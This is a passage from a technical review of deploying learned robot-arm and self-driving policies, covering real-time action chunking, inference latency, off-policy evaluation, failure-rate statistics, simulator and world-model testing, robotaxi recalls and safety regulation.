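2. After at least a set minimum number of actions, a background process takes the latest observation and starts a new chunk. It assumes that the computation will take as long as the slowest recent one, *d* steps.
3. The arm will carry out the next *d* actions of the old chunk in any case, so the process fixes the first *d* actions of the new chunk to match them, with a weight of 1. Later actions that overlap with the old chunk get weights that fall towards 0, and actions beyond its end are free.
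4. Every denoising step includes a correction towards the old actions:

$$v_{\text{guided}}=v+c\,(Y-\hat A)^{\top}\,\mathrm{diag}(W)\,\frac{\partial \hat A}{\partial A}$$

5. The controller switches to the new chunk as soon as it is ready and records how long the computation took.

In the formula, *Y* holds the old actions, *Â* is the current estimate of the finished chunk, *W* holds the weights, and *c* sets the strength of the correction. Black and colleagues had to cap *c* because the method became unstable with few denoising steps. The number of actions between computations must be at least the delay *d*, measured in steps, and at most the chunk length minus *d*. A 50-action chunk therefore allows a delay of at most 25 steps, or half a second.

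The tests used a two-armed robot controlled by the company's model π0.5, with tasks that included lighting a candle with a match, plugging in a network cable and making a bed. The 480 attempts took 28 hours of robot time. The model took 76 milliseconds per chunk, or 97 with the correction, and network latency added another 10–20 milliseconds.

Black and colleagues then added 100 and 200 milliseconds of artificial delay. The robot's rate of progress on the tasks didn't fall with real-time chunking, but it fell steadily when the robot paused to compute. Two versions that averaged overlapping chunks shook the arms enough to trigger the robot's protective stop at both added delays. Without added delay, the robot progressed faster with real-time chunking than with pausing, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

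This robustness is partly due to the tasks. A pillow doesn't move during a slow computation, so an old picture of it remains useful. Real-time chunking keeps the movement smooth but can't respond to a hand that appears while the frozen actions are being carried out. The pull towards the old chunk could also weaken the response just afterwards.

### Later versions

The correction is meant to compensate for the model's slowness, but it makes the model slower. *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (Black, Ren et al., 2025) moves the correction into training. The method takes a chunk of actions from a demonstration, gives the model the first *d* actions and trains it to produce the rest. The simulated delay, *d*, is chosen at random between 0 and 10 steps. The model thus learns to use the actions already under way as an input, as the theory of delayed decisions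 requires, and training needs only an ordinary log of demonstrations. On espresso making and box building, the method matched the original in success and task speed, with an average latency of 108 milliseconds instead of 135. The developer has to choose the range of delays in advance.

*VLASH* (2025) works out where the arm will be when the new chunk starts and gives the model that position. The picture is still old, so it doesn't show where a person will be by then. *FutureRTC* (2026) predicts the future observation as well. A2C2 instead adds a small network that uses the newest observation to correct the large model's actions at every step.

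*Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) compared all of these approaches except FutureRTC on 40 simulated arm tasks. The table gives their approximate success rates with the small model SmolVLA.

| Method | No delay | Delay of 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Switching chunks without correction | 61% | 10–12% |
| Real-time chunking | 75% | 20% |
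| Trained with delays of up to 4 steps | 57% | 33% |
| VLASH, trained with delays of up to 16 steps | 57–61% | 56% |
| A2C2 | 70% | 58% |

VLASH had an unfair advantage because it received the arm's true future position from recorded demonstrations. A2C2's result is more convincing because A2C2 also led in a second set of tests with fast-moving simulated objects, solving over 90% of tasks at a delay of 8 steps, while uncorrected switching solved under 40%. Both results favour a design in which a small, fast component uses the latest observation while the large model plans, though neither test used a physical robot.

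### How long the models take

The table gives measured times for one computation. The π0.6 and OpenVLA figures come from the two papers by Black and colleagues, the SmolVLA figure from Agouzoul, and the remaining one from *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026).

| Model | Hardware | Latency |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0, 5 denoising steps | RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card | 80 ms |
| π0.6, 5 denoising steps | Remote H100 server, including the network | 108 ms |
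| OpenVLA, 7 billion parameters, optimised for speed | A100 server card | 321 ms |
| SmolVLA, 0.6 billion parameters, 10 denoising steps | RTX 3090, an older desktop card | 405 ms |

The smallest model of known size here is also the slowest, so a low parameter count doesn't guarantee a quick response. Hardware and software matter as much as size. All four models control robot arms, but if the 10-billion-parameter driving model in NVIDIA's AlpaGym took as long as OpenVLA, a car at 15 m/s would travel 4.8 metres before responding.

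Theoretical estimates can be much lower than measured times. Agouzoul cites an estimate of 31 milliseconds for the 3-billion-parameter model π0 on an RTX 4090, but Black and colleagues report that on that card π0 spends 46 milliseconds just processing its images and instruction, before any denoising. The estimates Agouzoul cites also include 3 milliseconds for a data-centre card beside the robot and 273 milliseconds for one reached over a 4G connection and a slow cloud service, where the network accounts for nearly all the delay.

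Reducing the number of denoising steps helps some models more than others. Measurements in *Same Path, Less Time* (2026) imply that using a single step would cut SmolVLA's latency from 206 milliseconds to about 49, but π0.5's only from 150 to about 90, because π0.5 spends over half its time processing the images and instruction. *FlashVLA* (2026) instead attributes 75% of π0.5's time to producing the actions, and reports making that part up to 20 times faster. If the 75% figure is right, the whole computation would become at most 3.5 times faster. *RAVEL* (2026) refines pending actions continuously, so the robot doesn't have to wait for a complete new chunk.

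### Average and worst-case delay

Safety depends on the longest delay that can occur. Suppose a driving policy usually responds in 100 milliseconds but takes a full second once in every thousand responses. Its average response time is only 101 milliseconds, but a car at 15 m/s travels 15 metres during the slow response. At ten computations a second, a slow response would occur about every 100 seconds. The response time in the safe-distance formula therefore has to be an upper limit.

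Published measurements provide little information about that limit. In Agouzoul's test, SmolVLA with real-time chunking took 470 milliseconds on average, and 95% of computations finished within 489 milliseconds. In continuous operation, a slower computation would occur about every nine seconds. The test repeated one observation 100 times on a single card, too few runs to detect a delay that occurs once in 100,000 computations. A car that computes ten plans a second would have such a delay about every 2.8 hours.

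An engineer can make the delay constant by holding every action until a fixed deadline. A policy trained for that deadline then always acts at the expected time, but the machine can never react faster than the deadline. If a computation misses the deadline, a separate timer has to start a backup action such as braking. The leftover actions of a chunk can keep the arm moving smoothly, for half a second if there are 25 of them, but they are a poor substitute for the backup because the model computed them before it had any information about the new danger.

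### Which limits come from offline training

Long computations, slow networks and late responses to surprises affect any large policy, whether it learned from logged data, in a simulator or during real operation. A small policy trained on logged data can be very fast. FOCAL, for example, took 1.4 milliseconds per step.

Choosing among several candidate actions, as BCQ and FOCAL do, adds computation when the machine acts. The added delay is short with a small network but long with a large one. Black and colleagues measured another method that generates 16 chunks at a time with π0.5 and selects one. It took roughly 220 milliseconds, 2.3 times as long as real-time chunking. RECAP and TD3+BC avoid this delay because they use the critic only in training.

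A policy trained offline is first exposed to the machine's own delay after training has ended. A simulator can include a delay, as the TriFinger simulator did, and a robot that trains on the job is subject to the real one. A developer with only a log has to measure the delay separately and train for it. The developer can measure it without moving the machine, by running logged images through the computer that will control it, under a realistic load, and timing the outputs.

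## Can safety be shown before deployment?

Running a policy on logged images shows how quickly it chooses actions but not how safe those actions are, because the log records only what happened after the behaviour policy's actions. Off-policy evaluation tries to estimate from such a log how a different policy would perform.

### Estimating performance from somebody else's log

The basic method, importance sampling, gives more weight to the logged drives that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. With *n* logged drives of *H* steps, the estimate is

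$$\hat J(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_iR_i,\qquad w_i=\prod_{t=0}^{H-1}\frac{\pi(a^i_t\,|\,s^i_t)}{\pi_\beta(a^i_t\,|\,s^i_t)}$$

where *R_i* is the return of drive *i*. Averaged over many possible logs, the estimate is exactly right, provided that the behaviour policy sometimes takes every action the new policy might take.

The estimate from any single log can be far off, though, because each drive's weight is a product over every step. Suppose the logged drivers eased off or held their speed with equal probability at each step, and the new policy eases off 60% of the time. Each step in which the logged driver eased off multiplies the weight by 1.2, and each other step multiplies it by 0.8. The average weight stays at 1, but the average squared weight grows by 4% a step. Dividing the number of logged drives by the average squared weight gives roughly the number of drives by the new policy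 that the log is worth. At ten decisions a second, matching one drive by the new policy takes about 50 logged drives if each lasts ten seconds, and about 17 billion if each lasts a minute. A typical one-minute drive has a weight of about 0.000005, so a few drives with very large weights determine the estimate.

The real problem is harder than this example, which assumes the developer knows the drivers' probabilities. With human drivers, the developer must also estimate π_β, and small errors in the estimate multiply in the same way.

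The tutorial by Levine and colleagues describes several refinements. One weights each reward only by the steps before it. Another, the doubly robust estimator, starts from a critic's prediction and uses the weights only to correct the critic's errors. Both reduce the variance, but long tasks remain hard. A developer can also drop the weights and rely on the critic or a learned model, as RL-100's automatic check does. This gives a steadier estimate but leaves any errors in the critic or model uncorrected.

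Importance sampling cannot reliably estimate the rate of rare accidents, even on short drives. If the logged drivers crash on average once in 100,000 drives, a log of 100,000 drives has a 37% chance of containing no crash. The estimated crash rate is then zero for every policy, however reckless, because every weight is multiplied by zero. If the log contains one crash, the whole estimate depends on the weight of that drive. An action that nobody took, such as the swerve in the van example, adds nothing to the estimate because the log has no record of it to reweight. A policy that crashes only through such actions would therefore have an estimated crash rate of zero.

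Open-loop scores based on distance from the logged driver's actions are simpler, but they don't solve the problem. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) compared such scores with closed-loop driving in several simulated towns and found even weaker correlations than earlier work had. Giving more weight to errors made when the model was uncertain raised the correlation by 13% in the CARLA simulator. The paper also tested this weighted score on a small physical vehicle, but neither kind of score gives an accident rate.

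### Counting failures

The alternative is to run the policy and count. If each attempt fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of *n* attempts without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives

$$p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac3n$$

This is the rule that shields rely on too: with 95% confidence, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

Suppose an arm hands tools to people, and its developer wants to show with 95% confidence that it drops fewer than one in 1,000. That takes about 3,000 attempts without a drop, or 50 hours at one a minute. With one drop, the developer needs about 4,700 attempts, and with two, about 6,300. An arm that drops one tool in 2,000 meets this target, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 attempts without a drop.

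The limit for injuries has to be far lower. Showing a rate below one in a million takes three million attempts, which is 5.7 years of continuous work for one arm or about three weeks for 96 arms. The attempts also have to resemble the real work, because three million handovers to the same careful tester show little about the risk to a distracted stranger. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) calls evaluation one of the biggest bottlenecks in training policies for real robots, because training and test losses don't indicate success and statistically significant comparisons need long test schedules.

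The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimates that about 1.1 people died per 100 million vehicle miles on American roads in 2025. If each death counts as a separate failure, a car has to drive about 273 million miles without a death to show that it does no worse. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research institute RAND used the 2013 rate of 1.09 and got 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. They calculated that showing a fatality rate 20% lower than the human one would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. They concluded that test driving alone can't establish safety before the public uses the cars.

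Fleets have grown since. When NHTSA opened an investigation of Waymo in October 2025, it noted that the company's driving system had passed 100 million miles that July and was adding about two million a week. At that pace, driving 273 million miles takes 2.6 years, but the software doesn't stay the same for that long. Waymo replaced a release of 20 August 2025 with another from 5 November, eleven weeks later. Even if a single version had driven all 22 million miles in between without a death, by the rule we could only conclude that its fatality rate was below about twelve times the human one. A developer can carry evidence over from one version to the next only by assuming that the update made nothing worse.

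### Simulators as tests

A simulator can supply the missing miles, but the result then depends on whether policies fail there as they would on the road. *Sim2Val*, a method from NVIDIA, avoids relying on the simulator alone. In the on-road part of *Sim2Val* (2025), a real car drove through intersections, bends and stops under a learned policy. The simulator then recreated each event by replaying two seconds of the log and letting the policy drive for eight more. If *F* is the score of a real event and *G* the score of its simulated copy, the standard estimator of this type is

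$$\hat F=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i-\beta\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}G_i-\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}G_j\Big)$$

where *k* is the number of additional simulated events and β is a coefficient fitted to the paired scores. If the *n* real events happened to be unusually easy, their simulated copies will also score higher than the other simulated events, and the bracket corrects for this. A simulator that is equally lenient everywhere does no harm, because the leniency cancels.

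With many simulated events and the best β, the variance falls by a fraction equal to ρ², the squared correlation between *F* and *G*. *Sim2Val* reports a ρ² of 0.57 for scenes at intersections and 0.52 for scenes near long vehicles, which roughly halves the variance, as doubling the number of real drives would. NVIDIA reports that simulated drives in AlpaSim cut the variance of important real-world measures by up to 83%, equivalent to nearly six times as many real drives.

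The on-road measures included the car's distance from the centre of its lane and from the nearest road user. Both vary on every drive, so their simulated and real values can be correlated. If none of the real drives ended in a crash, every *F* for crashes is zero, the best β is also zero, and the simulator does not improve the estimate. The method therefore makes it easier to estimate measures that vary on every drive, but not fatal crashes.

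Public benchmarks usually have no such link to real driving. The 0.90 correlation that Wang and colleagues found is between NAVSIM and another benchmark, Bench2Drive, which consists of 220 simulated routes, each built around one difficult situation. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) calls Bench2Drive the default closed-loop benchmark for policies that drive from camera images, and examines its comfort score. The score's thresholds come from a different benchmark, nuPlan, and the paper notes that earlier work had not investigated whether they still measure comfort in a closed-loop test.

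### World models for robot arms

Researchers have begun to test policies for robot arms in world models, networks that predict the next camera image from the current one and the robot's action. The policy acts on each predicted image, and the world model predicts the next, until the attempt ends. *WorldGym* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) used a second model that understands images and text to judge whether each simulated attempt succeeded. The world model preserved the ranking of the policies and reproduced the arm's movements well, but it was poor at showing objects realistically once the arm touched them, which is when many of the important failures happen.

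Results improved quickly. In *RoboWorld* (2026), the imagined scores of eight policies correlated at 0.989 with their scores on RoboArena, a leaderboard of tests on real robots. The comparison took 100 hours on one data-centre graphics card. Even with only eight policies, a correlation that high is unlikely to be due to chance.

As with driving benchmarks, a world model can rank policies correctly and still give them the wrong scores. Suppose three policies fail in 30%, 20% and 10% of real attempts, and a world model predicts 15%, 10% and 5%. The ranking correlation is perfect, but every predicted failure rate is half the real one. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) says that a world model used for testing should preserve the ranking, success rate and risk profile of the real policies, but its key measure is also a ranking correlation.

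World models can underestimate or overestimate how well policies perform. In *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026), world models trained on a general robot dataset underestimated the policies' performance. Further training on recordings from the tasks themselves raised the correlation to 0.87, with 20 attempts per task. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both world models tested made tasks easier than they were in reality. That comparison used only five real attempts for each policy and task, so one bad attempt could change a policy's average by up to 20 percentage points. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports strong correlations on four tasks, including hanging a rope along a route and grasping mugs, with scores slightly higher than in reality.

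That last study drew its 20 starting positions per task from the world model's training distribution. This is a sensible first test, but a world model learns from logs, so, like a critic, it is less reliable for unfamiliar actions. If no recorded arm ever pushed a glass off the table, the model's prediction of how a glass falls is a guess. A developer can use such a model to discard poor policies before trying them on hardware. Estimating the rate of rare injuries would require evidence that the model reproduces those injuries, which none of these studies tests.

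### Crash rates of cars already on the road

Ordinary crashes are common enough to count once a large fleet is driving. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, found that Waymo's cars had about 65% fewer crashes than human drivers in 2025, according to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*. Waymo claims a 94% reduction in accidents with serious injuries. In December 2025, BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reported the company's figures as 80% fewer crashes with injuries and 91% fewer with serious injuries. The institute's lower figure also covers minor crashes, so it doesn't contradict Waymo's.

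Any such comparison has to use human driving from the same places and conditions, because a robotaxi company can keep its cars off the roads and out of the weather they handle badly. The record also applies only to one company's system, not to self-driving cars in general. Engadget reports that Tesla's robotaxis had more accidents than human drivers during their introduction in Austin, Texas.

Crash counts can also miss injuries that happen without a collision. Engadget summarises a TechCrunch report, based on workplace-safety data, that cars from Waymo and Amazon's Zoox injured dozens of test drivers in 2025. The injuries included sprains and whiplash, and sudden braking was the most common cause. Safety filters usually fall back on braking, so engineers also have to count the injuries it causes. In Wuhan, China, a malfunction stopped at least 100 robotaxis in the road, which shows how one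 fault can affect a whole fleet at once.

### What recalls show about unprepared-for conditions

Good average performance can hide a condition that the software handles badly. In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect must report and fix it, and these recall reports give dates and causes that crash statistics lack. The driving systems they describe are not known to be trained by offline reinforcement learning, but the reports show how deployed software of any kind handles conditions its developers did not prepare it for.

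In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for school buses with flashing red lights and then drove on. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software had long included a feature to stop cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. The fault appeared only after a release of 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions, which the feature relied on. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting behind or beside a bus as an obstruction and moved it.

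Waymo's monitoring found the first known event on 22 September, though the company only later connected it with this fault. Engineers identified the cause in October, and an update reached the last of the 3,067 cars on 17 November, 56 days after the first known event. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 16 million miles in that time. Waymo counted 12 police citations and no collisions. It decided to issue a recall on 2 December, when every car already had the fix.

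The table compares this with three recalls from 2026. The details come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) on construction zones, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) on floods and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) on smoke.

| Company and condition | Cars | First event in the report | Software fix on all cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, school buses | 3,067 | 22 September 2025 | 17 November 2025, after 56 days |
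| Waymo, motorway construction zones | 3,871 | 11 April 2026 | 29 June 2026, after 79 days |
| Waymo, flooded fast roads | 3,791 | 20 April 2026 | Still in development on 6 May 2026 |
| Zoox, heavy smoke | 105 | 20 June 2026 | 15 July 2026, after 25 days |

The causes differ. Zoox's software could fail to detect heavy smoke, and an empty car drove into the scene of a fire before braking hard. Waymo's car detected the flood, on a road with a 40 mph limit, but slowed down and kept going. Better perception would not have helped, because the decision was wrong. In the construction zones, some cars drove past signs closing a ramp, and others drove between cones because the software prioritized avoiding other hazards.

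Restricting where the cars drove was much faster than changing the software. On the day of the flood, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads likely to flood. A developer of an offline policy could do the same, since these restrictions require no retraining. But someone must first recognise the dangerous condition, and all four reports begin with an event on a public road.

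A fix can also be incomplete. Waymo said that its November update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, but the Austin school district reported five more incidents that month, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. Waymo stated in its recall report that the update had passed validation before release, so either the validation failed to detect a problem or the later incidents had other causes.

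The construction problem also came back. Between 1 October and 6 November 2026, eight Waymo cars entered closed motorway lanes, and three more did so on 9 November, after the company had introduced new restrictions. These figures come from *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong about Waymo's recall filings. California then barred Waymo from its motorways, and the company stopped driving on motorways in the rest of the country. It was still working on a remedy on 20 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

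Another recall filed that month concerns police officers directing traffic and is an example of missing memory. In May 2026, a Waymo car correctly stopped for an officer. Passing vehicles then blocked its view of the officer, and when the junction ahead looked clear, the car drove off and hit another vehicle. The software had not retained the instruction to stop. It would have passed a test that shows the car an officer and checks whether it stops. Waymo completed the update on 6 November, about six months after the collision.

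### What the law requires

American law does not generally require a company to prove to the federal government that a driving system is safe before using it. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) notes that those standards do not explicitly cover fully driverless systems. The states decide who may test and operate the cars, which is why California could impose its ban. NHTSA acts mostly after deployment. It can investigate and, if a company refuses to recall a defective system, order a recall.

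Under these rules, a company can usually send a retrained policy to its whole fleet without federal approval, which also lets it send out fixes quickly. One software update introduced the school-bus fault, and another delivered the remedy. TTNews' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke* reports that NHTSA also wants to set competence standards for automated vehicles before President Trump's current term ends.

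The United Nations vehicle forum adopted two sets of rules for automated driving in June 2026. One is a global technical regulation, which countries such as the United States can write into their own law. The other is UN Regulation No. 185, for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. Regulation 185 can't apply before the end of January 2027, because the treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. It will enter into force only if no more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had reported that the rules were expected to enter into force within about a month.

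The rules require a driving system to be free of unreasonable risk and to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer must submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence for each claim. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) lists the other main duties, which include an audited system for managing safety, proof that simulators and other tests are credible, a data recorder, and reports on serious events after deployment. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a proposal of 10 June that would also require manufacturers to document the scope and limits of every simulator they use.

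The rules set no minimum mileage or maximum crash rate. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on the safety case and on monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. Given the mileage figures above, a mileage requirement would have been either impossible to meet or too low to prove much. Without fixed thresholds, however, two authorities can judge the same evidence differently. The motoring federation FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* describes the rules as the start of an evolving framework and not as final proof that the technology is safe.

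A separate regulation, UN Regulation No. 156, has covered software updates since 22 January 2021 (*Governable Individuals*, 2026). It requires manufacturers to run a controlled update process and to check whether each update affects anything an authority has approved. If it does, the manufacturer may need to have the approval extended before releasing the update. A manufacturer that retrains a policy every few months can follow this process and test each new version. If every car updated its own weights while driving, each would soon be running a different version that no authority had assessed.

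From 20 January 2027, the EU Machinery Regulation replaces the older directive covering robot arms. It requires an outside body to assess machines that use a machine-learning system with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" to perform a safety function. The manufacturer's risk assessment must include foreseeable hazards that will arise as the behaviour evolves, and such a system must not take the machine beyond its defined task and space for movement. A later change that the manufacturer did not plan can count as a substantial modification if it creates a new hazard that requires new protective measures. Whoever makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties.

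The regulation doesn't define self-evolving behaviour. The clearest case is an arm that updates its weights at work. It is unclear whether the term also covers a policy with frozen weights that adapts through memory, or one that the manufacturer retrains and reissues. The regulation requires an outside assessment only if the learned system performs a safety function. A manufacturer whose arm keeps learning therefore has a legal reason, as well as a technical one, to leave the speed and force limits to a conventional safety controller that the learned policy can't change.
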